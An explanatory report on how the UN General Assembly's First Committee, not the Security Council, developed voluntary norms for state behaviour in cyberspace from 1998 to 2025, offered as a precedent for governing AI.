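# UN cyber norms made in the General Assembly's First Committee instead of the Security Council, as a precedent for AI

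## What can the First Committee and the Security Council each do?

The First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly deals with disarmament and international security. The UN has also done most of its work there on how states should behave in cyberspace, which it usually calls their use of information and communications technologies (ICTs). According to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), that work began with a Russian resolution in 1998 and has continued through six groups of experts and two larger working groups. During that time states agreed on eleven voluntary norms, and in 2026 a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, replaced the last working group.

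The Security Council is much smaller than the First Committee and has much stronger legal powers. It has debated cyber threats but has adopted nothing on cybersecurity as a subject in itself. In 2024 the First Committee also began work on military AI. How good a precedent its cyber work sets, both for AI in war and for catastrophic risks from AI, depends largely on what each body has the legal power to do.

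Both get their powers from the United Nations Charter, the treaty of 1945 that founded the organisation. Seven of its articles matter most here:

- Article 10: the Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations on it to members or to the Council.
- Article 11: the Assembly may recommend general principles on peace, security and disarmament, but must refer to the Council any question that needs action.
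- Article 12: while the Council is dealing with a dispute or situation, the Assembly makes no recommendation on it unless the Council asks.
- Article 24: members give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security.
- Article 25: members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions.
- Article 34: the Council may investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to one, to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace.
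- Article 39: the Council determines whether a state has committed aggression, or whether something has broken or threatens the peace, and recommends or decides what to do about it.

Article 12 can seriously restrict the Assembly during a live conflict, but it matters less for rule-making. Its bar on Assembly recommendations covers a particular dispute or situation that the Council is handling. Article 11 makes the Assembly's power to recommend on specific questions subject to that bar, but not its power to recommend general principles. On that reading, the Assembly can keep drafting principles for cyberspace while the Council deals with a particular cyberattack.

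### The Assembly and its First Committee

All 193 UN members have one vote each in both the General Assembly and the First Committee, which is one of the Assembly's six Main Committees. The UN General Assembly's *Rules of procedure* bar committees from introducing new agenda items on their own initiative, so the Assembly assigns items to them at the start of each session. In September 2025, it gave the First Committee items 90 to 106, plus two on planning and working methods.

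The committee then meets through October and into November. It holds a general debate, then discussions by theme, and finishes with what the UN calls "action on drafts". UN News (2018) listed seven themes for that year's session, from nuclear weapons to the disarmament machinery. Cyber questions come under a rather vague theme, "other disarmament measures and international security".

Sponsors of a First Committee resolution submit a draft in writing to the Secretary-General, whose staff circulate it to all delegations, normally at least a day before any vote. In practice, negotiations take longer than that. In 2020, for example, Russia, China and sixteen other states put forward a resolution to create a new working group on ICT security, and the draft was revised before it reached a vote. Delegations often ask for separate votes on single paragraphs, which lets a state record its specific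 objections without opposing the whole draft. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the reports of the First Committee* (2024) shows thirteen such votes on a single draft, the one on military AI. If a draft would cost money, the Secretariat also issues a statement of the budget implications.

A draft passes in committee if it gets more yes votes than no votes. Abstentions do not count, and a tie means rejection. *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (Mráz and Filipová, 2026), a chapter from the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the committee's vote on the 2020 draft as 104 in favour, 50 against and 20 abstaining. The committee adopts many drafts without a vote because no delegation asks for one.

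The committee then reports to the full Assembly (the plenary), where the same states vote again. The plenary normally waits for the committee's report before deciding, and under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* it debates the report only if a third of the members present and voting want to. Most members don't want to, so this stage is quick. In December 2024 the Assembly got through 72 First Committee texts and nearly 200 recorded votes in two meetings on one day, according to the United Nations press release *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. The Assembly adopted the 2020 cyber draft on 31 December that year, by 92 votes to 50 with 21 abstentions, as resolution 75/240, the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2020).

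That last result, 92 votes out of 142, is just under 65 per cent. Article 18 of the Charter requires a two-thirds majority in plenary for "important questions", including recommendations on the maintenance of international peace and security. United Nations lawyers advised in 1977 that the Assembly has no power to vary the majorities set by the Charter, whether by a standing rule or case by case, so it must have treated the resolution as an ordinary question, which needs only a simple majority. That is defensible, since the resolution mainly set up a working group. It also means that a simple majority can start a UN process on a security subject, here over the objections of fifty states.

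The fifty states could largely ignore the result. The Charter lets the Assembly "make recommendations" on peace and security, but members promise to carry out only the Council's decisions (Article 25), not these recommendations. The Assembly does have binding authority over the UN's own affairs. It approves the budget and divides the expenses among members (Article 17), and it can create subsidiary bodies (Article 22). Resolution 75/240 therefore created a working group, but no state had to attend it or change its own conduct.

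Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, describes Assembly resolutions as not legally binding but potentially "normative", meaning that they can shape what governments expect of one another. How far they have done so in cyberspace is an empirical question that the voting rules cannot answer.

### The Security Council

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, which they cannot serve consecutively. The other 178 UN member states have no vote in the Council, although it acts on their behalf too. It can invite one of them to join a discussion when it considers that state's interests specially affected.

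Every Council decision needs nine votes. Any nine are enough on procedural matters, such as whether to put an item on the agenda. On all other matters, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution by voting no, even if the other fourteen members support it. The Charter's wording suggests that all five must vote yes, but by long practice an abstention does not block a resolution. A permanent member therefore cannot prevent a meeting by itself, but it can veto any substantive resolution proposed there. The ten elected members have a weaker, collective power to block, because any seven of them can keep a resolution from reaching nine votes.

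The Charter puts one limit on the veto. When the Council votes under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, a member that is party to the dispute must abstain. Members have no such duty under Chapter VII, which covers enforcement, so a permanent member may veto sanctions against itself.

Chapter VII gives the Council powers that no other UN body has. Once it has determined under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists, it can order measures short of force, such as cutting off trade, transport or communications (Article 41), and authorise military action if those would not be enough (Article 42). Security Council Report, an independent organisation that tracks the Council's work, describes determinations under Articles 34 and 39 as more political than legal. The Council has wide latitude in making them. In 2014, for example, it found that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was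 a threat to international peace and security.

Not every paragraph of a Council resolution is binding, however. Article 39 allows the Council either to recommend or to decide, and lawyers rely heavily on the verb in each paragraph to tell which it has done. Article 26 makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans for a system to regulate armaments, but it must submit those plans to UN members rather than impose them.

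The Security Council can also adopt a presidential statement, a formal text that its president issues on behalf of all fifteen members. It needs consensus, so any member, elected or permanent, can block it. A statement carries less weight than a resolution, but members will sometimes accept in a statement what they would not accept in a resolution.

An Arria-formula meeting is even less formal. It is named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who began the practice in 1992. One or more Council members invite the others to a session, usually with outside experts and often with states from outside the Council, and no decision follows. Such meetings are useful for introducing a subject that some members do not want on the formal agenda. Security Council Report says they have familiarised members with ICT security and other new technologies.

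### Expert groups and working groups

It is hard for 193 delegations to draft norms line by line in an annual session of a few weeks, so the Assembly has delegated that work. It has used two formats for ICTs.

The General Assembly asks the Secretary-General to convene a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small body with seats spread among the world's regions. Each chosen state sends an expert, typically a diplomat or official who negotiates with their government's position in mind. The first cyber group, which met in 2004 and 2005, had 15 members, and later groups grew to 25. States without a seat see the result when it is finished.

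An Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) is open to every UN member. Two have dealt with ICTs, the first from 2019 to 2021 and the second from 2021 to 2025. Companies and campaign groups have found it harder to get in. According to Mráz and Filipová, the second group let accredited organisations attend formal sessions and speak at one set aside for them, but any state could object to an organisation's accreditation, and only states negotiated.

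Although they differ in size, a GGE and an OEWG both work towards a report of findings and recommendations, which they adopt by consensus, meaning that no participant objects. The Assembly can then endorse the report in a resolution. Each group has a fixed term, two years in some cases and five for the second OEWG, after which the Assembly must agree on a successor or let the talks lapse.

A single government can block a report in the First Committee's cyber groups too, because they work by consensus. One government out of 15 could block the first GGE's report, and one out of 193 could block an OEWG's. The 2016–2017 GGE ended without a report. But a majority in the Assembly can still vote to create a new group the following year, as the 2020 resolution shows, whereas no majority in the Council can override a veto.

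### Treaty rules, voluntary norms and confidence-building measures

The texts that come out of these bodies ask different things of states, and people often call all of them "rules".

A treaty rule legally binds every state that has joined the treaty. For example, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires members to refrain from the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The International Court of Justice has held that the Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed".

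A voluntary norm describes what a responsible state should do but creates no legal duty. Under one of the eleven cyber norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts with ICTs. A government that ignores this norm breaks a political commitment and may face criticism, but the norm gives nobody a legal claim. The same conduct can still violate existing international law, because states in both the GGEs and the OEWGs have affirmed that international law, including the Charter, applies in cyberspace.

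A confidence-building measure is a practical arrangement that makes misunderstanding less likely. The second OEWG set up a global directory of contact points so that a government facing a serious cyber incident can find the right official in another government and ask what is happening. States can take part even if they disagree about nearly everything else.

The Assembly most easily produces norms and confidence-building measures. It can also produce treaties, but these bind only the states that choose to join. In 2024 it adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which deals with crime rather than how states behave towards one another. When the convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, 72 states signed it, though signing is usually only a first step towards being bound. The Security Council can bind all 193 member states, including those that had no say in the decision,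 if nine of its members vote in favour and no permanent member votes against.

The same vote can therefore defeat a resolution in the Security Council but have no effect in the First Committee. In November 2024, the First Committee approved its draft on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia opposed and 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations press record of the meeting. Russia's vote alone would have been enough to defeat a resolution in the Council. The First Committee's draft passed despite Russia's opposition, though Russia remained free to disregard it.

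## How did cyberspace reach the First Committee, and what did its experts agree?

Russia, which voted against the First Committee's draft on military AI in 2024, first brought cyberspace to the committee. On 23 September 1998 it sent the Secretary-General a letter with a draft resolution attached, and the UN circulated both to all members. In the letter, Russia warned of a possible "information weapon", as destructive in its way as weapons of mass destruction, and argued that the UN should start discussing "international information security".

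According to *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunication* (Tikk-Ringas 2012), a short history of the First Committee's work on information security, Russian diplomats first sought a joint statement on the subject from the US and Russian presidents. They got only a few words on it in a broader joint security statement of 2 September 1998, and three weeks later they took the issue to the UN.

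Most accounts of Russia's motives begin with American military power. In the later *Cyber arms control and resilience*, the same author, now writing as Tikk, describes Russia as wary of US information warfare doctrines and of how fast the technology was spreading. *Cyber Norms and the United Nations* (Cristiano and Broeders, 2020) treats the draft as an attempt to start negotiations on a treaty about the use of ICTs in conflict. RUSI's *UN Norms*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, says Russia wanted to constrain the United States in a military technology where Russia was far behind. These explanations are broadly compatible, since a state that expects to lose an arms race has good reason to want a treaty.

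The draft became much milder on its way through the committee. Russia's first version proposed an inventory of information technologies to prevent military uses comparable to weapons of mass destruction. The version it introduced on 28 October 1998 asked governments whether "international legal regimes" were advisable, according to a press release from the United Nations (1998). The final text asked only about "international principles" and no longer included the word "weapon". The First Committee approved the draft without a vote on 5 November, according to another press release from the United Nations (1998). The General Assembly adopted it, also without a vote, on 4 December.

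The result, resolution 53/70, is less than two pages long. The UN General Assembly called on states to consider threats to information security and invited them to send the Secretary-General their views on the problem, basic definitions and possible principles. It also asked the Secretary-General for a report and put the subject on the following year's agenda. The agenda item let Russia raise the subject every autumn, and the Assembly passed a new resolution under the same title each year.

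### Information security and cybersecurity

The two sides disagreed about what they were trying to protect. Russia's "information security" covered information itself as well as computers and networks. In a 1999 submission to the UN, quoted by Tikk-Ringas, Russia included "individual and social consciousness" in the area it wanted to secure. It counted the mass manipulation of a country's population to destabilise the state among the threats.

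The United States and its allies wanted to talk about whether network infrastructure was reliable, available and free from tampering, which is roughly what Western governments mean by "cybersecurity". They objected on free expression grounds to any definition of security that included the content of messages.

Under the Russian definition, a foreign website that publishes embarrassing reports about a president might be a security problem, while the narrower definition covers only cases where somebody breaks into a computer. In comments to the UN in 2004, the US government warned that the Russian proposals would give governments a right to ban information from abroad that they considered disruptive "politically, socially or culturally".

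The US had other objections. It thought criminals, hackers and terrorists were the main threat, and that governments should respond by making the misuse of computers a crime and by protecting their own systems. It called a convention on military uses "completely unnecessary", because the law of armed conflict already covered them. That law, also called international humanitarian law, limits how the parties to a war may fight and whom they may attack. The US also doubted that a disarmament committee was the right place for a subject that included trade, policing and intellectual property. Australia and the European Union states had similar doubts.

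These arguments were reasonable, but they also suited a country that led the field and had little to gain from new limits. Russia's position suited Russia just as well, since it would have curbed American military power and given international approval to controlling information at home. Brazil suggested in 2005 that the UN treat crime and terrorism separately from cyberwarfare. The UN eventually did something like this for crime, through a separate convention.

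### The first three expert groups

For five years governments did little more than submit written views. Russia proposed a Group of Governmental Experts in 2001, according to Tikk-Ringas, or in 2002, according to HCSS (2021), a Dutch security research centre, which adds that Russia had already tried several other UN venues. The Assembly agreed to a group in December 2003, and five groups met over the next fourteen years. Their reports share the same long title, so diplomats usually refer to them by document number.

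| Group | Members | First to last session | Chair from | Result | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | July 2004 – July 2005 | Russia | No substantive report | A/60/202 (procedural) |
| Second | 15 | November 2009 – July 2010 | Russia | Consensus report | A/65/201 |
| Third | 15 | August 2012 – June 2013 | Australia | Consensus report | A/68/98 |
| Fourth | 20 | July 2014 – June 2015 | Brazil | Consensus report | A/70/174 |
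| Fifth | 25 | August 2016 – June 2017 | Germany | No substantive report | A/72/327 (procedural) |

All five permanent members of the Security Council had an expert in each of these groups, so any of them could have blocked any of the reports. The experts also changed little from group to group. Andrey Krutskikh for Russia and Michele Markoff for the United States each sat in at least four of the five.

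The first group, which Krutskikh chaired, failed. The Secretary-General's report, *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2005), gives only "the complexity of the issues involved" as the reason. Krutskikh told the First Committee that there had been too little time, and that even with translation the experts "spoke different languages" on the essentials. He later said that Russia, China, Brazil and Belarus had wanted a new international regime, while the United States and the Europeans had rejected any mention of disarmament.

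According to a July 2015 fact sheet from the UN's disarmament office, the experts could not agree on how strongly to stress the threat from states' own military use of ICTs. They also disagreed over whether to discuss the content of information or only infrastructure, and particularly over a claim that states should control content crossing their borders as a matter of national security. Finally, they argued over help and technology for developing countries.

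RUSI attributes the failure to US opposition. That is probably fair for the first dispute, given what Krutskikh and the Americans said about disarmament. It is less fair for the second, where the United States refused to accept a controversial idea about controlling speech, and Russia and its partners could have saved the report by dropping the idea.

Relations then got worse. Russia opened its annual resolution to co-sponsors and gathered 30. From 2005 to 2008, the United States was the only country to vote against it. The resolution still passed each year, and the 2005 version included a request for a second group of experts.

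By the time that group met in November 2009, governments had more reason to take cyber security seriously. Estonia had suffered a major cyber incident in 2007, and cyberattacks had hit Lithuania and accompanied the war in Georgia in 2008. Government statements in all three cases pointed to Russian involvement. The Obama administration was also more willing to cooperate, and had begun talking to Russia and China about cyber security. In 2010, the United States co-sponsored the Russian-introduced resolution for the first time (Maurer 2011).

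Krutskikh chaired again, and this time the group produced a modest report. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2010) makes five recommendations: more dialogue on norms, confidence-building measures, exchanges of information about national laws and strategies, help for less developed countries, and a search for common terms. RUSI credits the South African expert with getting the help for less developed countries included. It also traces the ideas about confidence-building to Cold War agreements on European security, which appealed to a Russian chair with long experience of arms control.

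The experts agreed partly because they put off the hardest questions. They had no common definition of information security, so they recommended looking for one. Russia still wanted a binding agreement and the United States still did not. According to Tikk-Ringas, China denied that existing law on when states may go to war and how they may fight applied to information threats at all.

In June 2013 the third group's fifteen experts concluded that international law, "and in particular the Charter of the United Nations, is applicable" to the ICT environment and essential to peace there (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information*, 2013, paragraph 19). States therefore did not have to wait for a cyber treaty before they could call an operation illegal, because existing rules such as the Charter's ban on the threat or use of force already applied.

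Each side gained something in the surrounding paragraphs. The experts agreed that state sovereignty applies to ICT activities and to equipment on a state's territory, which mattered a great deal to Russia and China. They also agreed that security efforts must go "hand-in-hand" with respect for human rights. They wrote that states must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts and should seek to prevent non-state groups from using their territory for unlawful ICT activity.

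The experts did not agree on how the law applies, which is the main difficulty, and left that to "further study". They did not say when a cyber operation amounts to a use of force, or when it is serious enough to count as an armed attack, which would allow the victim to defend itself by force. Nor did they say whether a state violates another's sovereignty if its spies enter a government network but damage nothing. Their section on norms and law did not mention the law of armed conflict.

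*Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) finds that, more than a decade later, states are still divided over how the rules on sovereignty, intervention and force work in practice. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* reports no consensus on whether a cyberattack can qualify as an armed attack.

The experts in 2013 also firmly opposed sharing the work with companies, although companies own many of the networks. RUSI describes a dinner that a large American technology company organised for the negotiators that year. The host asked whether any of them wished to speak, but nobody did, and the dinner ended soon afterwards.

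### The eleven norms of 2015

Voluntary norms offered a way to avoid the argument over a treaty. In 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed an International Code of Conduct for Information Security. Germany, the Netherlands and Australia were suggesting political commitments of their own. Krutskikh said at a conference in 2012 that a "soft law" approach was possible, a change from Russia's earlier insistence on legal regulation. The third group began work on norms, and the fourth group, which had twenty members, wrote most of the list that states still use.

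The list is in paragraph 13 of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2015). In plainer words, states should:

1. cooperate to make ICTs more stable and secure, and to prevent harmful practices;
2. consider all the relevant information after an incident, including its context, its consequences and the difficulty of attribution (establishing who was responsible);
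3. not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts with ICTs;
4. consider how best to share information, help each other and prosecute terrorist and criminal uses of ICTs;
5. respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression;
6. not carry out or knowingly support ICT activity that breaches their international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or otherwise impairs its service to the public;
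7. protect their own critical infrastructure;
8. respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, and to appropriate requests to curb such attacks from their own territory;
9. take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain for ICT products secure, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and the use of harmful hidden functions;
10. encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly, and share information about remedies;
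11. not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad.

Only the sixth and eleventh norms directly restrain what a state's own hackers do to another country's systems. Most of the others concern cooperation and routine security measures. None mentions espionage, which RUSI says UN negotiators routinely leave out because it is too sensitive.

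RUSI considers the list the high point of all the UN's cyber negotiations. Grigsby's *The 2015 GGE Report*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations when the text came out, was less enthusiastic and noted how much of the language was recycled from earlier reports. These views don't really conflict, because much of the content was old, but Russia, China and the United States had never before all agreed to a list this specific.

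The experts attached two general limits to the norms. In paragraph 10 they wrote that norms do not seek to limit or prohibit action "otherwise consistent with international law". In paragraph 14 they accepted that some states, especially developing countries, might not be able to implement the measures until they had the capacity. Many of the norms also contain their own limits. An imaginary case shows how much these limits matter. Malicious software shuts down the electricity grid in country A, and investigators trace it to servers in country B.

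**Critical infrastructure.** If B's armed forces planted the software, whether they violated the sixth norm depends on whether the attack was legal, because the norm covers only a state's activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". In peacetime, deliberately cutting off another country's electricity would very probably be illegal. In a war, B could argue that the grid supplied A's army and was a lawful target. If that was right, B would not have breached the norm. An attack on a civilian hospital would be much harder to justify.

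The norm also applies only if there is damage or impairment. B could therefore enter A's grid, copy the engineering plans and leave dormant software behind for a future crisis without clearly breaching it. RUSI proposes a new norm against this kind of preparation in peacetime. The existing norm also covers only activity that "intentionally" does damage, so if B had attacked something else and its software had spread to the grid by accident, B could say that it never meant to do the damage.

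The experts also did not define critical infrastructure. They recommended that states share their own views of what it includes, so two states could easily disagree about whether a television network or a bank counts. The norm's biggest weakness is that it depends on international law, and the experts had not agreed how that law applies.

**Use of territory.** If a group in B carried out the attack without the government's involvement, the third norm still says that B should not "knowingly" allow this. B does not have to monitor every network in the country, and if it knew nothing, it has not breached the norm. If it knew but lacked the skills to stop the group, it can point to paragraph 14. A might suspect that B was deliberately ignoring the group, but it would have trouble proving it.

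The term "internationally wrongful act" also creates a legal difficulty, because it normally means a breach of international law that is attributable to a state. On a strict reading, a criminal gang working for itself does not commit one, so a government that tolerates the gang does not breach this norm. The experts may not have intended so narrow a reading, because elsewhere in the report they wrote of non-state groups committing "such acts". The third group's 2013 wording, "unlawful use of ICTs", would have covered criminals more clearly.

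The experts noted that the presence of servers in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute an attack to that state, and that accusations "should be substantiated". This is sensible, since attackers often route their work through other countries, but it is also useful to a government that is responsible for an attack.

Under the eighth norm, state A can ask state B for help. B should respond to an "appropriate" request to mitigate the attack, with "due regard for sovereignty". The experts did not say who decides whether a request is appropriate. B could ask for more evidence, reply that its police are investigating and then do very little, or refuse and say that the refusal was its response.

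*Back to Square One*, a 2017 commentary from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, says the norm means that such a request "would not be denied", which is stronger than what the experts wrote. The norm also applies only to attacks on critical infrastructure, so B need not even reply under it if the attackers hit a private factory that nobody regards as critical.

The norms still have some value. A government that wants to cooperate can learn from them what other governments expect, and one that ignores every request will face pressure to explain why. But the norms leave plenty of room for states that want to avoid them, and the experts may not have been able to agree on much stricter ones.

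### Resolution 70/237

At this point the norms were only recommendations by experts from twenty states, and the other 173 UN members had not taken part in writing them. The Assembly dealt with this in the second half of 2015.

The Secretary-General passed the experts' 2015 report to the General Assembly. The First Committee had the report before it when it considered a new draft resolution that autumn (United Nations, 2015, A/70/455). The Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 70/237 on 23 December. According to a later working-group draft (United Nations, 2021), all member states thereby agreed by consensus to be guided by the 2015 report in their use of information and communications technologies.

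The resolution's careful phrase "guided by" did not turn the norms into law, and the limits in the experts' text still applied. But the resolution increased the number of governments that had accepted the text. After December 2015, a country that had never had a seat in an expert group could no longer easily say that the norms were somebody else's idea. Countries could also quote the norms to one another, including to the permanent members of the Security Council.

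The First Committee gave the cyber norms their standing mainly through a two-stage process. A small group that included all the strongest powers wrote the text, and the Assembly then extended it to all member states. Consensus mattered at both stages because it meant Russia and the United States had each approved the text twice.

In resolution 70/237, the Assembly also created a fifth group and asked it to study, among other things, how international law applies to states' use of ICTs. The third group had left this question open, and the fourth had only partly answered it.

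### The breakdown of 2017

The fifth group had 25 members and met four times. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2017), the Secretary-General reports that the experts were still considering drafts on the last day of their final session, in June 2017. According to The Cipher Brief, the chair kept the group open and circulated a revised text in July, but the experts could not agree on that either.

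They were stuck on three areas of law:

- Self-defence: Article 51 of the Charter recognises a state's right to use force in response to an armed attack.
- Countermeasures: a state that has suffered an illegal act may, within limits, break one of its own obligations to the offender in order to make it stop. It may not use force to do so.
- The law of armed conflict: if cyber operations form part of a war, the parties may not, for instance, aim them at civilians.

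The fourth group had written about two of these without naming them. Its experts referred to states' "inherent right" to take measures recognised in the Charter, plainly an allusion to self-defence. They also listed the law of armed conflict's principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, "where applicable". RUSI reports that Russia and China had objected to direct references to that law, arguing that they would legitimise conflict in cyberspace. In 2017 the United States and others wanted the names in the text.

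Cuba, which had not sat in any of the earlier groups, published an explanation of its refusal. According to CCDCOE, Cuba feared that the draft would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and legitimise cyber war. It thought the draft set the threshold between peace and armed conflict too low by treating severe cyberattacks like other armed attacks. A country that expected a powerful state to attack it in the name of self-defence had reason to worry about this.

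The United States took almost the opposite view. In a statement published at the end of the last session, Markoff, its expert, argued that states unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to believe they could act in cyberspace without legal limits. The US position had not changed much since 2004, when it rejected a new convention because the law of armed conflict already applied. If other states would not confirm that this law applied, the American argument against a treaty became harder to defend.

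Russia and China also opposed the draft, according to CCDCOE. Krutskikh blamed the failure on political polarisation. He argued that states should not have broad freedom to use countermeasures and self-defence until they could reliably attribute attacks. This puzzled CCDCOE because he had elsewhere called for states to treat cyberattacks as equal to armed attacks, which would make self-defence easier to invoke.

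Cuba's objection is stronger on self-defence and countermeasures than on the law of armed conflict. The first two permit a state to do things that would otherwise be illegal, and a mistaken attribution could lead it to do them to the wrong country. The law of armed conflict restricts how states fight and does not permit them to start a war, so confirming that it applies would mainly protect civilians. Opponents answer that discussing the laws of cyberwar makes cyberwar seem normal. That could be true, but states were already building the capabilities for it, as the fourth group's experts had acknowledged in 2015.

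The experts' failure to produce a new report ended the run of three consensus reports, and Russia announced that it would take its own proposals on information security back to the Assembly that autumn. But the experts had not withdrawn the old reports, and the Assembly's request that all members follow the 2015 text still stood. In 2021 a sixth group even managed to mention international humanitarian law by name. CCDCOE therefore went too far when it concluded that the failure took the legal debate "back to square one".

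## Why did the cyber talks split in 2018, and how did they become permanent?

After the experts failed to agree in 2017, Russia and the United States each asked the Assembly for a new negotiating body, and in December 2018 it created both. Russia's draft, adopted as resolution 73/27, created the first OEWG. The vote was 119 to 46, with 14 abstentions, according to Mráz and Filipová. Two and a half weeks later, the Assembly adopted the American draft as resolution 73/266, which created a sixth GGE, by 138 votes to 12, with 16 abstentions. The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 voted for both.

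Russia publicly argued that an open group would be fairer. No expert group had had more than 25 members, and Russia promised talks that would be "more democratic, inclusive and transparent". An open group also gave Russia a practical advantage, because Western states had held many of the seats in the expert groups, while in a body of 193 it could look for allies among developing countries that had never taken part.

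Russia's resolution also allowed the new group to change the existing norms or add to them. The resolution had its own list of thirteen "rules, norms and principles", which differed from the 2015 list. The 2015 experts had said, separately from their eleven norms, that accusations against states should be substantiated. Russia moved that remark into its list, which would help any government accused of a cyberattack.

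The United States and its allies thought Russia was rewriting a text that everyone had already accepted. They wanted a new expert group to build on the earlier reports. Small groups had produced three of these, and the format also suited the United States and its allies because it guaranteed them strong representation. To answer the complaint about exclusion, they added consultations with regional organisations and informal meetings open to all UN members. They also asked the participating governments to set out how they thought international law applied.

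### Two reports in 2021

The two bodies worked at the same time, and both adopted reports by consensus in 2021. The OEWG's report, finished in March, mostly repeated what the experts had agreed by 2015, but this time every UN member could negotiate the text. States also adopted ten principles for capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, laws and institutions they need.

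The sixth GGE, which finished in May 2021, went further by adding guidance on how to carry out each of the eleven norms, according to *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, an analysis by the German think tank interface. The experts also noted that international humanitarian law "applies only in situations of armed conflict".

Nobody had settled the disputes of 2017, so careful drafting probably explains part of this success. The OEWG's chair, Jürg Lauber of Switzerland, put the most contested material, including the law of armed conflict, into a summary under his own name that committed no government. The GGE kept its short passage on that law but added that recalling its principles did not legitimise or encourage conflict, which answered Cuba's main objection from 2017. Cuba also had no seat in the sixth GGE, so it could not have blocked the report.

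Russia and the United States also had good reasons not to obstruct the talks. Each had created one of the two bodies and sat in both, so either could have retaliated if the other had wrecked its group. Russia had also secured a second OEWG in December 2020, before the first had finished, and had little to gain from a breakdown. Later in 2021 the two governments jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming both groups' reports, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

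### A programme of action or another working group?

After the truce, states still disagreed about what should come next. In 2020 France and other states had proposed a "programme of action", a permanent UN forum that would help governments carry out their existing commitments. The UN had used the same format since 2001 to address the illegal trade in small arms. Russia and Iran preferred to continue with a fixed-term OEWG.

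The disagreement over the permanent forum's purpose was partly about a treaty. If the forum was meant to put voluntary norms into practice, a treaty would start to look unnecessary, whereas a mandate to negotiate new rules would let Russia keep proposing one. Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria had prepared a concept for a UN convention on international information security, which the European Union and its partners strongly opposed.

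The second OEWG began in 2021 with instructions to establish a "regular institutional dialogue", a phrase vague enough to cover either plan. In December 2022 the Assembly passed a resolution from each camp. France's resolution 77/37, with 74 sponsors, passed by 156 votes to 7, with 14 abstentions. It commissioned a report on the programme of action and, according to Mráz and Filipová, provided for a 2026 conference to establish the programme. Russia's resolution 77/36, with 28 sponsors, passed by 112 votes to 52, with 8 abstentions. It directed states to settle every such proposal by consensus inside the OEWG. At least 75 states voted for both resolutions.

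The UN was now close to repeating the split of 2018. Small delegations had found it hard to follow two sets of talks, and states as different as Ireland, India, South Africa and Nicaragua called for a single one. Russia itself began to speak in favour of a permanent body. In 2023 states agreed on one permanent forum, reporting to the First Committee, and in July 2024 they agreed on most of its structure. They provisionally called it the "open-ended action-oriented permanent mechanism". "Open-ended" came from the name of the working group that Russia wanted to continue, and "action-oriented" reflected the French proposal.

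### The final report of July 2025

By the last session, in July 2025, the main open question was how many thematic groups the new forum should have. The OEWG's chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, first proposed three: one on resilience and security, one on international law and one on capacity-building. Many African and Latin American states liked this plan.

The United States opposed the group on international law because some states had said they would use it to seek binding obligations. Egypt replied that any recommendation would need consensus anyway, and the United States could indeed have blocked a treaty text there. But a standing group on law would have kept the treaty proposal in regular discussion, which its opponents probably wanted to avoid. Gafoor dropped the law group and proposed two other groups instead.

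States adopted the report, A/80/257, by consensus on 11 July. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* compares the report with earlier drafts and with delegations' requests.

| Subject | Earlier draft or request | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force | A cyber operation may be a use of force if its scale and effects match those of a non-cyber one | No such sentence |
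| Humanitarian and human rights law | Many states wanted both in the section on international law | Neither appears there |
| Peaceful use | "Exclusively" peaceful purposes | No "exclusively", but a new reference to use consistent with international law |
| Critical infrastructure | A list of particular sectors | No list, but more on infrastructure that crosses borders |
| Checklist for carrying out the norms | Adoption | Further discussion |
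| UN fund and fellowships for capacity-building | Firmer commitments | Postponed |

The sentence on the use of force was the biggest loss. It would have partly answered a question that the experts had left open since 2013. European states, South Korea and Australia supported it, but Russia, Cuba and Iran wanted it removed. The United States also raised the practice of planting malicious software in another country's infrastructure for later use. The sixth norm does not clearly cover this practice, but there was no consensus to include it.

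The text that survived was fairly familiar. States reaffirmed that the UN Charter applies in cyberspace, including its ban on the threat or use of force, and that they should settle disputes peacefully. They named ransomware and commercial spyware as threats but dropped proposals to oversee spyware. They also left open the possibility of additional binding obligations, which Russia immediately said the new forum should pursue.

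Gafoor then asked members to support one short resolution, which Singapore would introduce, and to treat it as procedural so that nobody would reopen the bargain in the First Committee. The Assembly adopted it without a vote in early December 2025 as resolution 80/16, according to *UN Cyber Processes*, a guide from the British human rights organisation Global Partners Digital. No rule stops a future majority from creating a rival body, so the single track depends on states continuing to support it.

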